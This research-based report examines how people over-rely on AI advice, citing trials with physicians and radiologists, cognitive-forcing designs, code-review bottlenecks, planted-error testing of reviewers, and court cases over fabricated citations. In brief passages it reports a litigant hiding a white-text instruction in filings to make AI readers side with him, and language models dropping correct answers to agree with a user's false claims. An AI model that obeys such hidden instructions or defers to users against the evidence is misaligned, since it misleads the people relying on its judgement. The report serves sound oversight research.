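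Some of the disappointing results may come from the way researchers measure success. A person can learn that a model is bad at a certain kind of problem, correctly distrust its answer, and still get the problem wrong because she can't solve it herself. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) therefore measured how well people could predict whether a model would succeed or fail. At work, that ability helps even someone who can't correct the answer, because she can ask a colleague. The paper concludes that teaching people a model's typical failures could still reduce overreliance, although earlier attempts had limited benefits. Such teaching would work only if a few memorable patterns covered a large share of the errors.

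An office that pays for a course can test whether it works by training a randomly chosen half of the staff first, then giving everyone the same documents with planted errors before the other half takes the course. It should count how often staff reject correct material as well as how many errors they catch.

In a second trial, the Pakistani team tested giving trained physicians extra help as they made decisions. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage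 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

These cues may work less well outside the experiment. The researchers planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. When ChatGPT makes its own mistake, other models may be prone to the same one and give it a green light. The trial also tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it doesn't show whether an employer needs both.

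### Whether expertise protects people

Knowing the subject might protect people better than knowing about AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that tested this. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

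| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

More experienced radiologists did considerably better when the AI's suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group got more than half of those mammograms wrong. When the suggestion was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so a hospital that looked only at those cases could not have told which radiologists were able to catch an error.

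The suggestions were simulated, so the figures measure how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice, not how they perform with a real product. A 30% error rate after a perfect start is also unusual. Radiologists who had used a tool for months would have had more time to learn its faults or to stop looking for them.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, likewise reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. It also describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below baseline. This supports the view that bad advice is itself harmful, which the trial of 44 physicians couldn't establish.

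But experts can also lose more than novices from using a tool. Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, cite an earlier study by Povyakalo and colleagues of a computer aid for reading mammograms. The aid raised sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader finds, by 1.6 percentage points among the readers worst at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but lowered it by 14.5 points among the six best readers.

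The two findings are compatible because Dratsch and colleagues compared good advice with bad, while Povyakalo and colleagues compared reading with the aid and without it. An expert may resist wrong suggestions more often than a novice does and still perform worse with the tool than without it, because she would have found most of the cancers by herself. Experience in the subject is therefore a reason for an employer to choose a reviewer, but whether she should see the AI's answer before looking at the case is a separate decision.

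### Making people think before they accept

Cognitive forcing is a design that makes people think at the moment they decide. The idea comes from medicine, where it can be a checklist, a pause before a diagnosis or a requirement that the doctor explicitly rule out an alternative. Its record there is mixed. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which it improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias did. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 2014 trial in which it failed to reduce medical students' diagnostic errors.

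Buçinca and colleagues brought the idea to AI advice. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately, in some cases with a statement of how confident the AI was. Others met one of three obstacles:

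- they had to answer first, and could change their answer after seeing the AI's
- they had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion
- they saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last column combines the three obstacles, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | AI advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
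|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but people still accepted nearly half of the AI's wrong suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who faced an obstacle before seeing its advice did much better than people who saw the advice immediately, but much worse than people who had no AI.

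People also tended to do worse on the AI's errors when they liked and trusted the system more. On average, they rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a 5-point scale). They also liked and trusted them slightly less, but those differences weren't statistically significant. An employer that chooses the tool its staff most enjoy using may well pick the one that lets more errors through.

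The benefit also depended on the person. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys mental effort. When the AI was wrong, forcing helped people with high and low need for cognition find the right ingredient. But only the high group became significantly better at the whole task, which included choosing the best replacement. Their success rate rose from 2% to 11%, while the low group's rose from 3% to 6%.

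Another design gives people only part of the reasoning, so they have to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this in two experiments, one with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance on incorrect suggestions. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar idea, using advice that implied an answer without stating it.

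### When the answer is a text

Unlike people choosing an ingredient, who have to pick one answer, someone writing a document can keep both her own answer and the AI's, even if they conflict.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, observed this in an experiment with 34 people at a large company. Each person wrote replies to eight questions on topics such as parental leave and travel rules, using the company's policy document and a reply suggested by an AI. They were told to check the suggestion against the document. Half of the suggestions were hallucinations that sounded relevant but had no support in the document.

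The researchers tried three forcing designs, each on half of a participant's tasks. In one, people wrote their own reply before seeing the AI's. In another, they read the document first. The third highlighted the passages in the document that most resembled the AI's suggestion. Replies were better overall with these designs, but the designs did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. Participants often added the AI's text to a correct reply of their own, even when the two conflicted.

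The experiment split only 34 people among three designs, so it could easily have missed a real benefit, and it used an old AI model. Still, the behaviour is easy to imagine in an office. If Nithya had written down a policy's correct start date and the chatbot had then given her a different one, she might have put both in the briefing without noticing. A rule that people must write their own answer first therefore also needs to require them to resolve each conflict with the chatbot's answer before they finish.

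The people who had to write first on some tasks used more of the AI's text on the tasks where they didn't have to. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that these people were making up for their earlier effort. The difference could also arise if writing first made people use less of the AI's text.

### What the extra effort costs

In the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people were no more accurate overall with forcing than without it, even though they caught more of the AI's errors. They must have lost some accuracy elsewhere. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the averages imply the following success rates when it was right:

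- advice shown immediately: (56 − 0.25 × 8) / 0.75 = 72%
- cognitive forcing: (57 − 0.25 × 27) / 0.75 = 67%

Forcing thus raised accuracy by 19 points when the AI was wrong and seems to have lowered it by about 5 points when the AI was right. If people behaved the same way with other tools, forcing would produce more correct answers only when the AI was wrong more than about 21% of the time (5/(5 + 19)). This threshold is rough because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and could be partly chance.

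If an office's AI tool gets 5% of its answers wrong, requiring people to think first would correct about one wrong answer and lose nearly five right ones for every 100 answers. Even before counting the extra time, the requirement is worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer does at least five times as much harm as losing a right one. That can easily be true of a medicine dose but is unlikely for a routine summary.

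Some people already reject AI output too often. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined students' conversations with ChatGPT during quizzes. In 14.6% of attempts, students ignored a correct suggestion and answered wrongly. In about 4%, they followed an incorrect suggestion to a wrong answer. More friction would have addressed the less common problem, following incorrect suggestions, and might have led students to ignore even more correct ones.

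### Whether the person or the AI should answer first

The experiment with meals grouped answering first with other designs when comparing it with seeing the advice immediately. In 2026, Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. They gave 70 US physicians up to six diagnostic cases and a custom version of GPT-4. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, the physicians wrote down their own answers using conventional resources, then pasted them into the chat along with the case. The AI was then supposed to analyse the case independently, compare its view with the physician's and criticise both. All the physicians could revise their answers before submitting them.

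Physicians averaged 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% for the answers they wrote before seeing any AI output. The 3-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). On the final diagnosis and the next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% higher, a statistically significant difference. They were also slightly faster.

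This is evidence against a universal rule that people should answer first. But the trial didn't test how well either order protects people from bad advice. The researchers planted no errors, and the AI alone averaged 87%, so physicians who followed it were usually following good advice. The order that produces the best average with a strong AI may not be the best one for catching its rare mistakes, and no trial described here has compared the two orders on that.

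Wrong AI output can still mislead people who write their own answer first. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians who had already answered correctly on their own kept their answer only 64.6% of the time when the AI was wrong (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%).

Requiring people to record their own answer first makes the AI's influence measurable. Everett and colleagues found that, after physicians read the AI's opinion, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, fell in 12 and stayed the same in 83. When physicians see the AI's opinion first, nobody can make that comparison, because there is no record of what they would have said alone.

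### Keeping the person's answer out of the chat

The trial also found that showing the AI a physician's diagnoses can influence its own. Everett and colleagues examined 58 cases to see whether the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses. It did in 48% of cases when the AI had been shown them, and in only 3% when it hadn't. The researchers had explicitly told the AI to complete its own analysis before considering the physician's. A physician might take the agreement as confirmation, but an AI that repeats the physician's diagnoses provides little check on them.

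That version of GPT-4 is old, but newer models can behave similarly. Roy and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 yes-or-no questions about medical images, then introduced a false finding after it answered. Claude abandoned a correct answer in 1 of 13 cases when the finding came from a software tool, and in 10 of 13 when it came in a user's message that attributed it to a radiologist. The test was a small pilot, and the two versions differed in more than the named source, so the radiologist's authority may not be the reason. Either way, a false statement in the user's message changed most of the correct answers. Koyuturk and colleagues saw the same kind of contamination when people shared their rankings with an assistant.

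The person should therefore write her answer somewhere else, then ask the AI a neutral question in a new chat. If she wants criticism of her answer, she can show it to the AI after saving its first reply.

### A workflow that starts with the person's judgement

Amoei and colleagues propose that hospitals have clinicians record their own judgement in every case before they see the model's. If the two judgements differ, the case goes to a second, independent clinician. The proposal is conceptual, but experiments give some support to parts of it. The table adapts it for an office.

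| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Before opening the AI's answer, write a short answer of your own. | Designs of this kind reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues but didn't raise overall accuracy. Everett and colleagues found no overall advantage over seeing the AI's opinion first. |
| 2. Ask the AI in a new chat, without revealing your answer. | Three studies found that models can adopt a user's errors or views. None tested whether this step leads to better final decisions. |
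| 3. Compare the two answers and mark every conflict. | Ashktorab and colleagues observed people combining conflicting answers. No experiment here tested marking them. |
| 4. Settle each conflict with an independent source, or ask a colleague who hasn't seen either answer. | Sources improved accuracy somewhat in the study by Kim and colleagues. The second person is the proposal of Amoei and colleagues, who haven't tested it. |
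| 5. Keep the first answer and note why you changed it. | This makes it possible to measure whether the AI helps. Nobody has shown that it makes people more careful. |

An invented example from Amoei and colleagues shows what the fourth step could achieve. Out of 1,000 cases, the clinician alone is wrong in 80, the model alone is wrong in 60, and both are wrong in 15. If a second clinician reviews every case in which only one of them is wrong, the hospital finds 60 of the model's 75 errors (80%) by reviewing 140 cases (14%).

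The other 15 are harder to find, because the clinician and the model may agree on the same wrong answer. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in only about seven cases (9.5% × 7.5% of 1,000), so in this example they tend to fail on the same cases. To estimate its own overlap, an organisation needs records of what people thought before they saw the AI's answer. It also needs a reliable way to establish the right answer, which is easier for a diagnosis than for a policy recommendation.

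Sarah could do the first step by scoring a random sample of applications before she sees the tool's scores. Nithya would have found it harder, since she knew too little about the policy to write a response. She could have listed the questions the briefing had to answer and the official source for each. If she couldn't name a source, that would have been a good time to call someone who knew the policy.

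## Reviewing AI output at volume and testing the reviewers

Nithya had one briefing to check. A reviewer whose job is checking AI output may have dozens of documents waiting, and colleagues can generate more before the reviewer finishes reading the first. If most of the documents are sound, the reviewer can also go hours without finding an error, and so become more likely to miss the next one.

### Output grows faster than reading time

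Software companies have some of the best data on this problem because AI now writes much of their code. In code review, a colleague reads a programmer's change before it goes into the product. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) explains that this used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, but AI writes code faster than anyone can read it.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change at Meta grew by 105.9% in lines of code in a year and that developers submitted 51% more changes each, so each developer produced roughly three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting.

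Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Developers said that submissions had become larger and more numerous, and that some authors took too little care over code AI had written for them. The extra work can tire reviewers and lead them to skim or skip reviews. Of the 322 who answered questions about how their reviewing had changed, 71% said they now focused more on matters such as design and intent.

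Developers who used AI to help them review were no more likely to find it easy to keep up with reviews than those who didn't. The tools may still help, since developers with the longest queues may be more likely to use them. Developers rated employer support and resources for reviewing, and more checking by authors before they submit, as the most helpful measures. Only about 9% of those invited took part, so the survey may over-represent people with strong views.

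In another survey, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 14% said their organisation had clear, consistent standards for reviewing AI code. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). But *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also found that AI's large productivity gains in writing code had only partly reached released software, which is consistent with human bottlenecks later in production.

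Reports and presentations can pile up in the same way. In *‘Like drinking from a firehose’* (May 2026), Tate and Yang describe an industry panel they held for business students at Victoria University of Wellington. An employee can generate a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on a subject she doesn't know. An expert then spends hours reading, correcting and rewriting it. By their account, the author used to do about 80% of the work and the reviewer 20%, but now the reviewer does more than 80%.

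On those figures, one reviewer could once keep up with four authors, but now one author can keep four reviewers busy. If an office still had one reviewer for every four authors, and the authors generated reports all day, it would have about a sixteenth of the reviewing time it needs. Tate and Yang report that overloaded reviewers sometimes "let it go", and that some burn out and leave. Their replacements may be junior staff who are more likely to trust the AI. Tate and Yang's article is a comment based on conversations, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

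Armstrong and Shah (2026), whose group at MIT spent three years studying how companies use generative AI, report in the abstract of *Humans in the Loop* that professional and technical workers increasingly supervise a process instead of doing the work themselves. Some of the new jobs involve interpreting information and solving problems, but others consist of tedious reviewing, which doesn't hold an expert's attention well. The abstract refers to a study of more than 20 companies, while the executive summary refers to interviews and workshops with more than 50.

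### Rare errors are easier to miss

The vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cited apply only partly to this kind of work. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that people in such experiments watch for signals that soon disappear, whereas a radiologist can look at an image for as long as she likes. A person reviewing a document can do the same, so research on how people search for rare targets is more relevant.

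In an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, people missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later studies that found the same effect with road hazards, baggage and mammograms.

People might miss more targets because they become worse at telling them from everything else (lower sensitivity) or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to test these explanations. When targets were rare, people's criterion became much stricter, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but their sensitivity did not change significantly.

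The shift was not significantly smaller among professionals such as radiologists and baggage screeners than among novices. The true effect may be smaller than 1.8, because small studies reported the most extreme results, which can be a sign of publication bias. The experiments used images, letters and shapes, so the same percentages may not apply to false sentences in a report. But a reviewer who has approved 99 sound reports has a similar reason to expect the next one to be sound.

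This is hard to correct by telling people to slow down. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forced delays and searching in pairs. The only one that increased detection was adding short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, and it also increased false alarms.

In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports research in which people who received direct answers from an AI relied on it more over time. When it later gave them wrong guidance, they were less able to detect even obvious errors. Spatola argues that time pressure and productivity targets also turn careful review into routine acceptance.

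### What a reviewer needs

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) cites four requirements for effective oversight: the power to change what happens, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and fitting intentions. An employer can check the first two fairly directly. The other two depend partly on working conditions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists too little time, a badly designed interface, and lapses in attention, motivation or training as reasons people miss problems.

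*Human review*, audit guidance from the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), turns much of this into things an auditor can look for. The ICO regulates data protection, so the guidance is about AI decisions that involve personal data, but most of it would suit any review job. The table applies it to Sarah's job.

| Condition | What the ICO expects | What Sarah's employer could do |
|---|---|---|
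| Time | Enough resources for reviewers to give each task appropriate time | Measure how long a careful review takes and schedule it |
| Expertise | Appropriate qualifications and adequate training | Choose reviewers who know the job that applicants want |
| Access to sources | No separate item, but it names a lack of interpretability as a cause of poor review | Show her the full application and the scoring criteria as well as the score |
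| Authority to reject | Independence, influence on senior decisions, and a log of overrides with reasons | Let her change a score without asking for permission |
| Limit on caseload | A manageable caseload | Set a daily maximum and leave the rest in the queue |

If a careful review takes 12 minutes and Sarah has four hours a day for it, she can review 20 applications a day. If 100 arrive every day, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. Her employer can appoint four more reviewers, slow down the hiring or admit that most scores get no real review, but it shouldn't credit Sarah with 100 reviews a day.

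Access to sources matters because rereading a document often can't expose what is wrong with it. Hopkins gives two examples from court cases in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, AI-generated transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber who had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. In *Elliott v New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself used white text on a white background to hide an instruction in his filings for any AI system that read them to agree with him. A person reviewing an AI summary of such a filing could have missed the instruction that shaped it, although the court wasn't using AI to decide the matter.

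Hopkins also wants organisations to count the time spent reviewing. If a tool saves 10 minutes of drafting and an experienced colleague spends 15 minutes checking the result, the organisation has lost five minutes and moved the work to someone whose time probably costs more. That may still be worthwhile, but a manager who measures only the drafting will think the tool saves time.

### Approving one particular version

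Reviewing a document doesn't help if someone then sends out an unreviewed version. In *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026), in Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal, a lawyer filed a petition full of false citations and arguments, including a case that did not exist. He said he normally has AI software research and write a first draft, then verifies every citation and revises the text. He said he had done so this time and removed all the false citations, but had picked up the wrong version while making final edits and filed the AI's first draft.

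The court did not decide whether this account was true. It held that filing the wrong draft "does not excuse the failure to verify" the citations in the petition he filed, and referred him to the Florida Bar, which regulates lawyers. Under the Supreme Court of Florida's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), anyone who signs a court document in Florida now represents that the legal authorities in it exist and that the citations are accurate, so having checked a different draft is not enough.

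The lawyer promised to confirm in future that he was submitting the correct draft. That depends on the same person noticing the same kind of slip. Hopkins recommends tying each approval to a specific version so that any later change is visible. An office could do this as follows:

1. The author produces the file in the format that will go out, such as a PDF, and gives it a version number.
2. The reviewer checks that file and records the approval against its number.
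3. The system locks the file. Any edit creates a new version without an approval.
4. The person who publishes or sends the document can select only an approved file.

Software can also calculate a short code, called a hash, from a file's contents. Changing even one character will almost certainly change the hash, so the sender can confirm that she has the approved version without rereading it.

Version control would not have saved the petition, though, because the court also read the corrected draft and found that it left out clearly established law against the lawyer's argument. Florida courts had settled the point by 1979. Even if he checked every citation in the AI's draft, he missed the law it omitted. A reviewer's record should therefore state what she checked as well as which version, so that nobody mistakes a check of the citations for a check of the argument.

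### Planting errors to test the review

An employer can meet all these conditions and still not know whether its reviewers find errors. If they reject few outputs, the outputs may be good or the reviewers may be careless. Planting known errors tests the reviewers directly. Armstrong and Shah suggest doing this and rewarding staff for vigilance. The ICO lists a similar option, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation supplies deliberately misleading information to check whether reviewers' input is meaningful.

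Suppose an office puts errors into 25 outputs and mixes them with 475 sound ones. A reviewer flags 15 of the outputs with errors and 19 of the sound ones.

- Her hit rate is 15/25 = 60%.
- Her false alarm rate is 19/475 = 4%.
- The share of her flags that are right is 15/34 = 44%.
- Her overall flag rate is 34/500 = 6.8%.

The hit rate and the false alarm rate are what the earlier decision rule needs, provided that she fixes every error she flags and wrongly changes every sound output she flags. They can also be combined into a single measure of how well she tells bad outputs from good ones, called d′ ("d prime"):

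d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate) = 0.25 − (−1.75) = 2.0

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who flags outputs at random has a d′ of about 0. The formula assumes that reviewers' levels of suspicion about good and bad outputs follow bell curves of the same width, which is only roughly true.

The overall flag rate reveals none of this. The table compares three reviewers who each flag 34 of the 500 outputs.

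| | Errors flagged (of 25) | Sound outputs flagged (of 475) | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer above | 15 | 19 | 60% | 4% | 2.0 |
| Someone who flags almost at random | 2 | 32 | 8% | 7% | 0.1 |
| An excellent reviewer | 24 | 10 | 96% | 2% | 3.8 |

An employer that tracked only how often reviewers object would think that all three were doing the same job.

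A reviewer with a d′ of 2.0 can still catch fewer than 60% of the errors. If she becomes more reluctant to flag anything, as people do when targets are rare, she can miss many more errors while her d′ stays the same.

| Reviewer with a d′ of 2.0 | False alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Flags readily | 10% | 76% |
| As in the test | 4% | 60% |
| Flags reluctantly | 1% | 37% |

These reviewers need different help. Someone with a low d′ needs more time, more knowledge or better sources. Someone with a good d′ and a low hit rate can recognise errors but isn't reporting enough of them. Her manager should ask whether colleagues resent her objections or whether she no longer expects to find anything.

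### Making the test realistic

A reviewer who catches 15 of 25 planted errors has a hit rate of 60%, but that result is consistent with a true rate from about 41% to 77%. An office would need more than 90 planted errors to get within about ten percentage points. It can pool results from several reviewers or months to reach that number, but it shouldn't discipline someone for missing ten errors in a single test.

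The proportion of planted errors also affects the results. In the example, 5% of the outputs contained a planted error. If only 1% of ordinary outputs had errors and the reviewer performed the same way, about 13% of her flags would be right instead of 44%. But rarer errors would probably make her more reluctant to flag anything. To measure her performance under normal conditions, the office should plant errors rarely and test for longer. At one planted error per 200 outputs, a test with 25 errors would take 5,000 outputs.

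Frequent planted errors can also make people better at finding real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched displays for a rare letter T or O. In one experiment, they found 68.7% of the real targets normally and 74.4% when the researchers mixed in extra displays with planted targets. False alarms stayed below 2%.

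Detection improved mostly for the letter that the researchers planted more often. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%, while the rise for the other letter, from 66.9% to 69.9%, was not statistically significant. An office that plants only invented citations may therefore train its reviewers to find only those. It should also plant outdated dates, real sources that don't support the claim, and omissions, ideally copied from errors its AI tool has made.

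Airports already run a test like this. Many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictitious images of guns or explosives into X-rays of travellers' bags. When a screener spots one, the system immediately identifies it as a test. In the US, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training. Becker and colleagues note that the performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily judge how well the system works. They cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted it than at airports that hadn't.

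*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. Planted errors are a good way to measure reviewers, but an employer shouldn't count on them to replace a second reader where a missed error could be fatal.

Reviewers should get feedback on planted errors, especially the ones they miss. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped even without feedback, but they recommend giving feedback because people who received it did better overall. Telling reviewers after every output whether they were right could instead make them less likely to report errors. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards reporting nothing in experiments that gave feedback after every display, probably because most of the feedback confirmed that there was nothing to find.

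Some of the 475 "sound" outputs may contain real errors that nobody planted, so someone should examine all 19 apparent false alarms before counting them against the reviewer. The office also needs a list of every planted error and a reliable way to remove them, or one could end up in a published report. Locking approved versions also helps, as long as the system never lets a test version through.

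### Behaviour that suggests poor checking

Planted-error tests take time to produce results, but how people work might give an earlier warning. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling, typing and copying of the 77 people in the planted-misinformation experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe. Participants used a GPT-4 chatbot to rank items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarise a science article and plan a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. Liu and colleagues measured overreliance mainly by how much misinformation remained in people's final answers.

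| Behaviour | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | Copied or pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Did so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Starting the task | No typical pattern | Read the task or article carefully first |
| Consulting the chatbot | Went back to its answer for each item they ranked | Read its answer, then ranked the items themselves |
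| Editing | Scrolled quickly and pasted long passages | Changed particular words and sentences |
| Having doubts | Paused, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | No typical pattern |

The last pattern is the most worrying for an employer, who would see an employee asking critical questions in the chat log. One participant described discussing a disagreement with the chatbot and wrote that "it convinced me". But the researchers saw this pattern in a group of only nine people.

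None of these behaviours proves that someone is checking badly. A person may copy quickly because the deadline is short, and an expert may need only a moment to confirm something she knows well. Liu and colleagues say that task difficulty, time pressure and motivation could have influenced what people did, and that they had too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. They studied people producing their own work with AI, not professional reviewers.

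For a review team, similar signs might be approvals that come faster than anyone could read the document, or approvals of well-referenced reports by reviewers who opened none of the sources. At 250 words a minute, a 20,000-word report takes 80 minutes to read, so managers should ask about an approval that comes after five. They should use such signs to decide where to plant errors or reduce the workload. If they instead set targets for reading time or clicks, reviewers can meet them by leaving documents open and clicking on links without reading anything.

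### Choosing what to review

Software organisations disagree about how much code people should review. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM tells its AI agents that humans must not review code, while guidelines from the Debian software project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every change. Most offices can choose a policy between these two.

Suppose an office's AI tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 50 contain a serious error, and a careful reviewer finds 60% of the errors in whatever she reads. The office could have her review everything, a random sample, or the outputs that look riskiest. In an example from Adams and colleagues, a risk score that flags 10% of software changes catches 60% of those that later cause an incident. The table assumes that the office's risk score is equally good.

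| Method | Outputs reviewed | Errors among them | Errors the reviewer finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 1,000 | 50 | 30 |
| Random sample | 100 | 5 | 3 |
| Riskiest 10% | 100 | 30 | 18 |
| Riskiest 10% plus 50 of the rest at random | 150 | about 31 | about 19 |

Reviewing every output finds the most errors only if the reviewer has time to do it properly. If the office gives her the same total hours for 1,000 outputs as for 100, she has a tenth of the time for each. If she catches less than 36% of the errors when skimming everything, she would find more by carefully reading only the riskiest 10%. Errors are also much more common in that group (30% instead of 5%), so she is less likely to stop expecting them.

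Reviewing a random sample of the outputs that the risk score rates as safe prevents few errors, but without it nobody would discover new kinds of error that the score doesn't detect. The sample also gives an estimate of how many errors remain among those outputs, once it is adjusted for the errors reviewers miss. If reviewers confirm 13 errors in 1,000 sampled outputs and normally find 60% of errors, the sample probably contains about 22.

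Meta's RADAR system reviews code changes according to their risk, on a large scale. It checks who or what wrote a change, calculates a risk score, has a language model review the code and runs automated tests. Changes that pass can go into the product before a person reviews them, and the rest go to a human reviewer. Some kinds of automated change qualify for a higher risk limit only if they caused no incidents in the previous 60 days, and staff can switch off automatic approval for any kind that causes problems.

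By May 2026, Meta's automated review system, RADAR, had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and put more than 331,000 into use. Engineers later reversed the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and their rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth as high. But Meta selected these changes for their low risk, so the figures don't show that automated review is safer than human review. To test that, Meta would have to randomly assign similar low-risk changes to RADAR or a human reviewer.

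An office without a trained risk score can start with simple rules. It might require a full review of anything that goes to the public, affects an individual or cites a law that has recently changed, then sample the rest. When reviewers find a kind of error in the samples that the rules don't cover, the office can add a rule.

Sampling may not be enough for decisions about people. The ICO warns that without meaningful human review, people may be unable to exercise their right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with significant effects. If Sarah reviewed one application in ten, the other nine applicants could reasonably say that no person had considered theirs. Her employer would need enough reviewers to consider every application, or a tool that played a smaller part in the decisions.

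## Who answers for output that nobody checked

When an office checks only a sample of its AI output, some errors get through, and somebody has to answer for them. The best-documented test of a strict rule comes from the courts, where a lawyer who signs a document answers for everything in it. The other side has a strong incentive to look up the citations, and judges publish their decisions about penalties. Few offices have anything similar. Nobody was looking for mistakes in Nithya's briefing, and her employer would probably not have published them.

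### Two early warnings

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger sued an airline over an injury. His lawyers' research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so one of them used ChatGPT. Their submission cited at least six decisions that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such errors. The lawyer who used ChatGPT checked by asking it whether a case was real, and the colleague who signed the submission did not look up any of the cases. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers defended them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

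The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly. He also made the lawyers write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He punished them for defending the invented opinions as well as for citing them.

The story made news around the world. The programmer Simon Willison suspected at the time that the publicity would keep many other lawyers from making the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a blog post about the database, Willison (2025) calls his assumption naive.

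In *Ayinde v. Haringey* (2025), the High Court in London considered two cases together. In the first, a barrister challenging a council over housing for a homeless man had cited five cases that did not exist. She denied using AI, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or cited fake cases deliberately. In the second, a solicitor had relied on legal research that his client had done using AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited did not exist.

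Nobody had properly checked the citations in either case. The High Court referred both lawyers to their regulators. It found the barrister's conduct serious enough for contempt proceedings but decided not to start them. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre she worked with to pay £2,000 each. The court also said that lawyers already had guidance on AI, and that guidance alone was not enough.

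### What judges ordered in 2026

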